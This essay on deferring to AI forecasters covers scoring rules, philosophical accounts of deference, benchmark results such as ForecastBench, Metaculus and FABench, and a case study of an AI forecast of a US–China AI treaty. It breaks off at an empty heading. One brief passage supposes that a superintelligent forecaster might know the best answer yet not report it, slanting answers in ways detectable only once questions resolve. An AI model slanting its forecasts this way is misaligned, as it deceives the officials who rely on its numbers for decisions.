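# Deferring to a superhuman forecaster on long-horizon claims that cannot be checked

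## Forecasts, track records and deference

A forecast is a probability that someone assigns to a stated event before anyone knows the outcome, such as a 70% chance of rain in Paris tomorrow or a 4% chance that a government falls before December. The question resolves when the outcome is known, and anyone can then score the forecast. The time between the forecast and its resolution is the forecast's horizon. Governments, banks and insurers have long relied on people for forecasts. They can now also use AI systems, which have been approaching the accuracy of the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within about a year.

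The same systems will also answer questions about 2060. Suppose an official has used an AI forecaster for a year, on several hundred questions about elections, prices and court rulings, and its record is excellent. The official must now decide whether to pay for a national reserve of food and fuel against a nuclear war, and asks how likely such a war is before 2060. The system answers 8%. That estimate may be very good, but the question will not resolve before the official has to decide, and no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so there are no close precedents. Such a forecast is an uncheckable claim. The official does have a track record, meaning the system's scored forecasts on questions that have resolved, but none of those questions was about nuclear war.

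The official is the judge, who makes the decision, and the AI system is the advisor. Deferring means adopting the advisor's probability, wholly or partly, because the advisor gave it and not because one has checked the reasoning. Whether it makes sense to defer on claims about 2060 depends largely on whether the skill an advisor has shown on one sort of question transfers to another sort, or to a much longer horizon.

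### Scoring forecasts

A forecaster can be good in two ways. Calibration means that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The Brier score combines the two by averaging (p − o)² over all the questions, where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

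It is quite possible to have one of these virtues without the other. Take 100 questions on which the event happened 30 times, and three imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 30% on every question | perfect | none | 0.21 |
| Informed | 90% on 20 questions (18 happen), 15% on the other 80 (12 happen) | perfect | good | 0.12 |
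| Timid | 60% on the 30 that happen, 50% on the 70 that do not | poor | perfect | 0.22 |

The constant forecaster uses only the base rate, which is how often events of this kind have happened in the past. Its squared error is 0.7² = 0.49 on each of the 30 events and 0.3² = 0.09 on each of the 70 non-events, for an average of 0.21. It is perfectly calibrated, but its answers do not distinguish one question from another.

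The timid forecaster always ranks the questions correctly but scores slightly worse than the constant one. Its fault is easy to correct, because a judge who has its record can read 60% as "yes" and 50% as "no". The constant forecaster cannot be corrected this way because it gives every question the same probability. But the judge needs resolved questions to work out the correction, and it works for questions about 2060 only if the forecaster is timid about them in the same way as it was about last year's.

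Base rates can also explain more of a system's good scores than is apparent. If most of its questions are about whether an incumbent will win or a share price will stay above some level, it can score fairly well using past frequencies alone. It can't forecast nuclear war this way, because there is no such frequency to use.

### Events that happen once or never

The most important long-horizon questions are often about unlikely disasters, where large relative errors in the forecast barely change the Brier score. If the real chance of an event is 3%, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected score only (0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0004 worse than one who says 3%, which is tiny next to scores of 0.12 and 0.21. But anyone who used the 1% forecast to decide how much to spend on preventing the disaster would underestimate the expected loss by a factor of three.

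Counting outcomes works better, but it is slow. Suppose a judge wants to tell a forecaster whose "1%" events happen 1% of the time from one whose "1%" events happen 3% of the time. The judge accepts a one-in-twenty chance of wrongly condemning the calibrated forecaster (a one-sided 5% test) and wants a four-in-five chance of catching the other (80% power). The usual approximation for the number of resolved questions is:

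n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)]² ≈ 236

So the judge needs roughly 240 questions, or nearer 260 by an exact calculation. In 240 questions, there should be two or three events for the calibrated forecaster and about seven for the other. Ten questions are far too few to tell the two apart, because the chance of seeing no events is 90% for the calibrated forecaster and 74% for the other.

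The forecaster must have given about 1% on all 240 questions, and the questions must be independent. A hundred forecasts about wars in the same decade are not independent, because one large war could determine the outcomes of dozens of them. If each question also has a horizon of 35 years, the judge gets the results 35 years too late. A single question provides almost no evidence. If one estimate of the chance of disaster is 1% and the other is 3%, the absence of a disaster favors the lower estimate by a ratio of only 99 to 97. A probability for a one-off event is still meaningful, and the official can still budget by it, but whether the event happens will provide very little evidence about whether 8% was a good answer.

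### What it is to defer

Philosophers have worked out fairly exactly what it would be to take over someone else's probabilities. Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, starts from complete deference and, adapting a term that Haim Gaifman used in 1988, calls an advisor treated this way an expert. If P is the judge's probability function and P′ is one that the advisor may turn out to have, then for any proposition H:

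P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H)

A judge who defers to a weather forecaster will put rain at 60% on learning that the forecaster does. Rules of deference like this are usually modeled on David Lewis's principle about objective chance. As J. Dmitri Gallow (2023) summarizes it, someone who knows that the chance of an event is n should believe in it to degree n, unless they have an extraordinary form of evidence.

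Elga points out that the judge is deferring both to the forecaster's information and to her judgment, by which he means the way she forms opinions from that information. A forecaster who has all the data may still draw the wrong conclusions if she is drunk. Even when sober, she may lack a fact that the judge has. In Elga's example, the judge has been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, unaware of this, says 5%. The judge should then adopt the probability she would have if she knew, P′(H | X), where X is the judge's extra information. Elga calls an advisor treated this way a guru. Ned Hall, in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, makes a similar distinction between a database expert, who simply has more information, and an analyst expert, who is better at assessing what a given piece of evidence shows.

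The distinction matters for an AI forecaster because good scores alone don't show which sort of expert produced them. A system might do well on this year's questions mostly by reading more of this week's news than anyone else. That advantage shrinks quickly as the horizon lengthens, since this week's news contains little about 2060. Skill at weighing evidence is more likely to help at long horizons, though it may depend on having learned from questions that resolved.

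The expert formula has a technical flaw that matters for deferring to cautious advisors. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert modest if it is less than certain that its own opinions are the ones worth deferring to. Suppose the advisor is the best forecaster available but is only 70% sure of it. If the judge assumes that the advisor is the best, the judge must be 100% sure of it under that assumption, but copying the advisor's opinion would make the judge only 70% sure. So nobody can treat a modest advisor as an expert in the strict sense without contradiction, even though a sensible forecaster ought to be modest.

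"Deference Done Better" defines deference through decisions. A judge defers to an advisor if the judge would rather have any decision made with the advisor's probabilities than with the judge's own. This is provably equivalent to expecting the advisor's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. The paper also distinguishes deferring on everything from deferring only on certain questions. For example, a person may defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether last week's bananas are still edible. Similarly, a year of good scores on elections and prices is a reason to hand over decisions that depend on elections and prices, but a further argument is needed to hand over a decision that depends on whether there will be a nuclear war by 2060.

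Full deference is rarely right. Elga would believe a forecaster who was confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad. A judge might also be bad at picking advisors, and so should not trust even a perfect advisor absolutely. The alternative is partial deference, in which the judge moves part of the way toward the advisor's forecast. The essay *Local Trust* gives an example in which a better forecaster says 75% and the judge settles on 70%.

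The eggplant rule is harder to accept when the advisor is much better than the judge. Some of a superhuman forecaster's correct answers will look absurd to a human at first, and a judge who rejects every absurd-looking answer will lose the advisor's help where it is most useful. Elga gives no substantive answer to how far a judge should defer in a given field, calling the question huge, difficult and specific to the domain.

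### Grounds for deferring

In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman considers that question for a layperson faced with two experts who disagree. The layperson has no opinions in the field reliable enough to check the experts' answers against. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

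It is hard for a novice to judge an expert's argument directly, because most of its premises are specialist claims. Goldman suggests that a novice can instead watch how experts respond to each other. If one rebuts every point and the other leaves points unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more, even if the novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound. He is warier of relying on speed and polish, because a well-coached witness can show both. A language model replies to any objection immediately and in good prose, so an AI advisor's ability to produce rebuttals is very weak evidence that it knows more.

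Agreement is worth less than a head count suggests. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe H. The weight of their joint testimony is a product of two ratios:

[P(X believes H | H) ÷ P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, and H) ÷ P(Y believes H | X does, and not H)]

If Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio equals 1 and Y's opinion adds no evidence. This holds whether Y follows X always or only 40% of the time. Ten runs of one AI model, or several models trained on much the same text, may come close to this, and a judge who counts them as independent opinions will be too confident.

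Interests are easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence for judging experts. A novice who cannot answer the field's questions cannot mark the expert's past answers either, but Goldman points out that laypeople can sometimes check a statement later that they could not check when it was made. His example is an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether it would happen, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things before the rest of us can check must have some way of knowing that we lack. Experts confirmed by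 this test can then vouch for others or train them, so trust can spread to people with no checked record of their own.

We can believe an astronomer about the 2130 eclipse now because the same method has already predicted many other eclipses correctly, at both short and long range. The official has no such record of similar, resolved questions to help judge a forecast of nuclear war before 2060. At best, some resolved questions are loosely similar, and people can disagree about which ones count.

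A dispute about how much weight to give superforecasters on AI risk has produced a stricter list than Goldman's. Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so. The list allows four grounds for deferring. The first is a visibly good record in the exact domain in question, since people who are sound in their own field often hold wild views outside it. The second is strong selection for being right. A mathematician's surprising claim about mathematics deserves belief because mathematicians can check one another's work and the profession weeds out those who are often wrong. This ground weakens as fields become harder to verify, so it would support deferring to a physicist on settled physics far more than to a sociologist or a philosopher. The third is that the advisor's arguments keep proving correct wherever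 the judge can test them. The fourth is that the advisor is much more intelligent than the judge and is probably honest. Even this ground has exceptions, since many of the cleverest people alive a few centuries ago were superstitious.

Several hundred well-scored forecasts about elections and prices do not show that an AI system is superintelligent, which by definition means far better than people at practically everything. Appealing to a system's general intelligence is nonetheless tempting, because it seems to make a record in the same domain unnecessary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the broadest version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Principle of epistemic deference*, an entry on the effective altruist discussion site EA Forum, paraphrases it: a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than people's, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible.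 That conclusion is hard to reject if the premise holds, but a system that knows the best answer may not report it. Scores would eventually expose a habit of slanting answers, but only on questions that have resolved, which excludes a question about 2060.

One reply to those who insist on a track record in the very same domain is that where nobody can verify anything, the judge's own view is weakened along with the advisor's. The effects of AI over several decades, for example, depend on regulation, on how quickly firms adopt the technology and on the technology itself, and no one has a verified record in all of these. In such cases, averaging several partly independent opinions is probably better than relying on any single one, and people who find no clear expert are far too quick to fall back on their own view. It is also somewhat circular to dismiss an advisor for arguing badly when the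 standard of good argument comes from the views in dispute.

The stricter side can accept part of that last point. On that ground, a judge can only test arguments using their own reasoning, and an advisor who fails the test might still qualify on another ground. The rest of the reply seems right, within limits. The judge can't ignore the 8% just because the system has no record on nuclear wars, since an official whose private guess was 1% has no such record either. But the reply doesn't show that the system's advantage on one-year questions holds at 35 years. If that advantage has disappeared by then, the 8% is one more opinion to average with the rest.

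## The record of AI forecasters on short-term questions

The best AI systems now forecast short-term events about as well as the best people do. But the evidence comes mostly from indirect comparisons, and nearly all the questions resolved within a year, many within weeks.

### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on questions that nobody can answer yet. Earlier tests used questions about past events, whose outcomes might have been in a model's training data. The team releases a new set of questions every two weeks and scores the forecasts as the questions resolve.

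Each set now has 500 questions, half of them "market" questions and half "dataset" questions. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people have already estimated the probability of the event. Dataset questions come from templates that a program fills in from public statistics. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. A forecaster gives one answer to each market question but up to eight to each dataset question, for horizons of 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years.

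The human results date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered a sample of 200 questions. Their median forecasts were clearly more accurate than those of the best language model at the time (p < 0.001). Leading models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about as accurate as the median forecast in a survey of the public.

Two years later, much of that sample was still open. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) counts 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions as resolved, along with 521 of their dataset forecasts. The other 110 questions were dataset questions, each with eight horizons, for a total of 880 forecasts. Of these, 550 have a horizon of a year or less, so the dataset half of the human record covers horizons of only up to one year. The two halves count equally toward the overall score, so the 57 market questions carry as much weight as all the dataset forecasts together.

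New systems answer newer questions, which may be easier or harder than those of 2024. To adjust market questions for difficulty, the benchmark's operators subtract the squared error of the market's own price from the forecaster's. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. The operators then add back the market's average error over the whole pool of questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, and convert the result into an index:

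Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Someone who always answers 50% scores 50 on this index, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The superforecasters score 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or 75.6, down from 80.3 in April. None of their forecasts had changed, but the pool had become harder, which lowers everyone's index.

### Parity in July 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, argued in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up. For each leading system, the institute assumed that the system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters and calculated how often luck alone would produce a gap as large as the real one. The result was 41% for the top system, from a company called Cassi AI, 16% and 15% for two systems from xAI, and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. All four results were above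 the usual 5% threshold, so the differences from the superforecasters were not statistically significant.

A test on a limited number of questions will often miss a real difference, so finding none doesn't show that the forecasters are equal. The Forecasting Research Institute described the results only as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test of humanlike skill because they often require judgment about one-off events, whereas a machine can answer many dataset questions by looking up past frequencies. But in August the system led by only 76.6 to 75.6 on the index, or 0.0047 in adjusted Brier score, and the 95% confidence interval around each score was about seven times as wide as the lead.

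Cassi's system spends much of its effort gathering information. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material on each, and discards what is stale or irrelevant. It also collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. So it is at least partly what Hall would call a database expert.

The sharpest criticism came from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses. Its *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems, which improve every month, are being compared with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a normal part of their method. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published earlier, in April, put the average at around eight forecasters per question, whereas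 even a basic job for a client typically uses 16 or more.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, but the institute concedes the main point, that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable over time. One part of the worry, that the superforecasters were lucky in their mix of easy and hard market questions, seems unfounded. When Dominus corrected for the mix, their adjusted score moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. This correction doesn't show how well superforecasters would do today, working together and using AI tools. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

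### Copying the market

ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for each market question, taken ten days before forecasts are due. A model can get a respectable score by submitting that price as its forecast. The benchmark's operators found that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point. Good Judgment objects that nobody has checked whether the current top systems do something similar.

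Seeing the market price certainly improves forecasts a lot. The operators run their own simple models with and without it, and Dominus found that the typical index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Resubmitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' changes to the price made the forecasts less accurate.

The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. A fairer test is therefore whether a forecaster improved on the market price. Dominus tested 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better.

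The correction matters because some forecasters will beat the market by luck. Of the 527, about 90 might have been no better or worse than the market, and chance alone would put roughly two of those 90 clearly ahead of it. Two were clearly ahead, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it topped largely the same market scores.

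Dominus's description of the result also needs a qualification. The benchmark compares entrants with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price they were shown and has a Brier score of 0.0767 instead of 0.0843. An entrant who copied the price in the prompt would therefore do slightly worse than the benchmark price. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 69 beat the older price, although that count does not account for luck. These results suggest that few AI systems add much to a market price, but they do not show that none can.

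Some people say that their systems do much better with real money. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who told him that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believes such claims. They don't contradict the benchmark, since a trader can choose to bet only where the price looks wrong, while a benchmark entrant has to answer every question. But people whose systems did well are also more likely to report their results.

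The *Financial Times* ran a separate test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, an AI system did as well as the market and cited market trackers as a main source in its written reasoning. The company also says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and that in September 2025 they kept their forecast of a cut at 100% while the market's was in the low 90s. The Fed makes only about eight such decisions a year, so this is weak evidence about forecasting in general.

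### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids the frozen baseline by giving the same new questions to its professional forecasters and to AI bots during the same months. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then combines the forecasts of ten professionals and those of the ten best bots, and scores the two teams against each other. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

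| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | no |

The spring result comes from 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Wilson (2026) reported on December 1, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that the summer gap was even smaller (p = 0.935). Good Judgment's July post cites Metaculus as evidence that its professionals lead by a large margin. That claim fits the seasons up to mid-2025 but not the two since.

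This is better evidence of parity than ForecastBench provides. Individual professionals still have an edge over individual bots. They took the top four places and six of the top ten in the summer, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help, as all 274 together scored −12.08. Metaculus combines its professionals' forecasts by formula, so the contest doesn't test how well they could forecast as a team that argues and revises.

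The Metaculus Cup is a looser, open competition. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that an AI system from Preseen, a company he works with, came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On August 20, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. He compares these results to exhibition matches and does not think they settle whether AI is as good as human forecasters. The fall Cup, which Metaculus (2026) lists as ending on January 1, 2027, has no final result yet.

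### Forecasting without the price

In live contests such as ForecastBench and Prophet Arena, researchers must wait for questions to resolve before they can score the forecasts. A backtest is faster, but it is valid only if no information from after the forecast date leaks in. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) built a backtest called FABench, with 287 yes-or-no questions posed as of July 1, 2026. They tested agents based on eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents could search about 20 million news pages saved before that date and live web pages that another model had screened for later information, but they could not open prediction-market sites.

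Searching improved every model's score. On the 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract, all eight models trailed the market by 1.8 to 10.8 index points when answering from memory. With search, six of them scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 above it. This is some evidence against the charge of copying, because the leading agents reached the market's level without being given its price. They may still have read news stories that quoted the odds, and 54 questions are too few to show that any model is better than the market.

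Over all 287 questions, the best agent's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast. It was about 27% lower than that of a constant 62% forecast, which matches the share of questions that resolved "yes". The agent's index of 58.4 is not directly comparable to Cassi's 76.6 on ForecastBench, because the two question sets differ greatly in difficulty. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, while many FABench questions are about whether a figure will come in above or below its latest value, which is often close to a coin flip.

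On 76 questions, about a quarter of the total, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, both with and without search. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have that many such questions, because anyone who leans the wrong way on a question does worse than 50% on it, and a calibrated forecaster who gives every favorite a 75% chance will lean the wrong way a quarter of the time.

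In one case in the agents' research logs, several models used a launch date from social media instead of a newer official statement. In another, every published forecast had overestimated a film's opening weekend, and the agents found and repeated that consensus. More searching can't fix the second kind of error, because the public sources are themselves wrong.

Good accuracy did not guarantee good calibration either. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored within one index point of each other, but GPT-6 Astra's stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 6 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by about 11. This difference should matter to someone who sets a budget by the probabilities, though it may not matter to someone who only ranks outcomes.

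### How accuracy varies by topic and horizon

The agents' average index in FABench ranged from 63.2 on health to 49.8 on weather and 49.1 on culture. A constant forecast of 50% would have done slightly better on weather and culture. On geopolitics, searching helped little on average and lowered one model's index by 4.8 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because coverage of open conflicts is mostly commentary and rival predictions. The finding is tentative because there were only 15 geopolitical questions, but it suggests that searching may not help much when an official asks about nuclear war.

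There is much less evidence on how accuracy changes with the forecast horizon, partly because ForecastBench's headline scores pool all horizons. Market prices on ForecastBench give one indication of how fast information goes stale, since the ten-day-old price has about 10% more squared error than the current one.

An earlier FABench run used 232 questions posed as of March 1, 2026, with deadlines 18 to 306 days away. Searching barely helped in that run, and it lowered the best model's score. This could mean that current news is less useful for longer-range forecasts. But the agents were also limited to 20 searches and page reads per question instead of 100, which might explain the whole difference.

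Deadlines can overstate how long questions took to resolve. Those in the July set run to 184 days, with a median of 62, but the set includes only questions settled by mid-September. Every forecast in it was therefore resolved within about eleven weeks, and a question with a December deadline was included only if something settled it early.

The longest horizon on which AI forecasters have a substantial scored record is one year, from ForecastBench's 365-day forecasts on dataset questions. This excludes models trained only on old texts, which researchers can test against later history. A few market questions took longer to resolve, including one from July 2024 that resolved in July 2026, but the models that answered it were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which superforecasters beat easily.

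The systems that reached parity have a much shorter record. Cassi's entry is dated May 10, 2026, and the institute announced parity 67 days later. If Cassi first submitted forecasts on that date, none of its dataset forecasts beyond 30 days had come due by the announcement, and its oldest forecasts of any kind are still less than seven months old. The first three-year forecasts on ForecastBench, made by models and superforecasters in 2024, will come due in July 2027, and the first ten-year ones in 2034.

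Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of questions.

### How much better forecasts could get

AI forecasters may not do much better than people if people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who regard AI as a "normal technology", think people are close to that limit. In their view, some error is irreducible because the outcome depends on things that no forecaster, however intelligent, could know in advance.

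In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves predicts that AI will become wildly superhuman at most things but only slightly superhuman at forecasting, because most events people care about are roughly as chaotic as next month's weather. His evidence is a study he coauthored in 2010, in which prediction markets for ball games and film revenues beat very simple statistical models by only 3% to 6% in root mean squared error.

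Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a bad guide to how much better forecasting can get. Leagues use drafts and salary caps to keep games uncertain so that people will watch. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than guessing 50% every time, while the professionals' score on Metaculus, where many questions are geopolitical, is 0.13 better. He gives about a 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people.

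To estimate how far, he uses three rough comparisons, which he calls anchors. They use a scale on which an average person scores about 0, professional forecasters 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100.

| If AI improves on the best people by as much as... | AI's limit | Its forecast where the market says 50% and the event will happen |
|---|---|---|
| prediction markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% |
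| the elite forecasting team Samotsvety improved on ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| chess programs improved on human champions | 85 | 62% |

Alexander bases his chess anchor on handicaps. When computers first beat the world champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough to give humans the advantage again. Programs can now give up about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three because he assumes they are still improving. Three pawns is roughly three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, so he allows AI three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals on Metaculus.

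This last step is unreliable because his own figures put that gap anywhere from 5 to 15 points. Tripling it and adding it to Samotsvety's score gives a limit of anywhere from 55 to 95. He acknowledges that the numbers are napkin math. Even the most generous of his three anchors moves a 50% market only to 62%, which would be useful but far from clairvoyant.

If Reeves is right that small accidents compound over time, a forecast for 2060 can't do much better than a sensible base rate. An official would then gain little by preferring a superhuman forecaster's number to a competent person's, and would have reason to distrust a very confident forecast about a chaotic matter. A tie between AI and human forecasters on short-term questions would also be weaker evidence that they are equally capable, because two forecasters who have both reached the limit of what can be predicted will tie even if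 one is far more capable.

Alexander thinks that some distant questions, such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, may be more predictable than a ball game. Someone who understood both AI and economics well enough might work out nearly the whole answer, so a superhuman forecaster's lead could be larger on that question than on next month's news. Nuclear war seems harder to predict, since it could depend on a false alarm or one leader's temper. Alexander's reference points all come from chess and short-term forecasting, and Reeves's data come from games and films, so neither has measured how predictable the world is over 35 years.

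## The AI forecast of a US–China treaty that its reader set aside

In July 2026 Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on what each country's data centers were doing. The system from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, gave 1%, and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander writes that his movement had recently committed fully to bringing about such a treaty, and that he had an "uh oh" moment when he saw the number. He then decided that the question was outside what these systems are probably good at, and did not give up on the treaty. He admits that this is "a bad look", since he predicts in the same essay that other people will be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters.

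Alexander reacted differently to another long-range forecast in that essay. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, and he asked whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. FutureSearch's system took five minutes, charged $8, cited 212 sources and gave 7%. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that 50 years of vaccine research had failed, that few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness, and that nobody in the US counts colds well enough to verify a fall. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the wording. Alexander called this agreement "not bad". He said that ideally one would wait until 2040 to find out, but he did not call the question out of range.

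### What the treaty forecast was about

The AI forecasts differ from the movement's hopes partly because of how the question was worded. Alexander's essay gives no deadline for the treaty, but a fuller version of FutureSearch's answer, posted by a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, concerns a treaty before 2035. The answer lists political obstacles, including that both countries are racing and that a summit between Trump and Xi had produced only vague talk of guardrails. It also describes cryptographic verification as a nearly prohibitive further obstacle, because the hardware is six to eight years or more from deployment and neither country has ever given a rival that kind of access. Without the verification requirement, the system's estimate rose to 3–7%.

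Taken at face value, these answers imply that only 14% to 33% of such treaties would include cryptographic verification (1% ÷ 7% and 1% ÷ 3%). The system predicted that any verification would rely on inspectors, audits and energy monitoring instead. The movement's members would presumably be nearly as pleased with such a treaty, so the 1% forecast covers a narrower event than the one they care about.

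The movement's best-known proposal is Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind "AI 2027". In it, the US and China strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. The group's *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, though "plausible enough to aim for". The plan's authors give it or something like it a 5–20% chance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a summary of Luisa Rodriguez's interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo. Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) is the loosest version of the question, since it counts any treaty that controls or monitors AI development.

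| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's system | treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic verification | before 2035 | 1% |
| Preseen's system | the same kind of treaty | not stated | 2.2% |
| FutureSearch's system | treaty to slow AI, any or no verification | before 2035 | 3–7% |
| Plan A's authors | Plan A or something like it | not stated | 5–20% |
| Metaculus users, in an older snapshot | any treaty that controls or monitors AI | 2035 | 30% |

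Nearly all of these estimates could be reasonable at once. Before deciding whether to defer, a judge should check that the advisor has answered the judge's own question.

It's also unclear how literally to take the 1%. Readers of Astral Codex Ten found that FutureSearch's system gave 1% both to Apple going bankrupt within four years and to contact with extraterrestrials within a month. One suspected that the system rounds anything lower up to 1%. If so, its answer on the treaty shows only that it rated the treaty very unlikely.

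### Were his reasons good ones?

Alexander's main reason for setting aside the treaty forecast is that the question is out of distribution, meaning unlike the questions these systems have learned from and been scored on. Almost all the questions in their record did resolve within a year. But the colds question has a horizon of 14 years, compared with about nine for the treaty, and nobody has ever halved the number of colds. If a long horizon and a lack of precedents rule out the treaty forecast, they also rule out the colds forecast.

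He could reply that a treaty on AI depends on how AI develops, and that a world with much more powerful AI may not resemble the past. FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, takes this worry seriously in The Transcript Desk's interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here*. One of the best human forecasters he has worked with expects to lose to AI on ordinary near-term questions but to have a huge edge in a world that AI has transformed. Schwarz thinks AI will eventually win there too, but says this is hard to test, and that people aren't very good at imagining such a world either. However, this isn't a reason to treat the two questions differently, because the forecast on colds also depends on how AI develops. FutureSearch's answer called halving colds an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration".

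Alexander's other reason is that AI experts have outperformed superforecasters at predicting AI progress. That evidence is about human superforecasters, and a treaty depends mostly on diplomacy. But in FutureSearch's answer, a treaty is plausible only after a severe AI disaster or a sudden leap in capabilities, and a forecaster who underestimates AI progress will underestimate the chance of both. The system may also have picked up the superforecasters' views. When a reader asked it about human extinction by 2060, its answer cited the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts and favored the superforecasters' view.

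A more promising objection is that FutureSearch's answer may contain a factual error. It puts the verification hardware at least six to eight years away, while Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), says the technology would take one or two years to get ready. He may have information that the system lacks, in which case Elga would advise asking what the system would forecast with that information. The answer would probably still be no higher than 3–7%, since that was the estimate with the verification requirement removed.

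Alexander is not a neutral judge of the hardware, because he recommended grants to organizations building it. Schwarz says he wants AI development to slow down, so his product's answer seems to go against his interests. That makes it less likely that FutureSearch deliberately slanted the forecast, but it does not make the forecast accurate.

### The excuse that fits every unwelcome forecast

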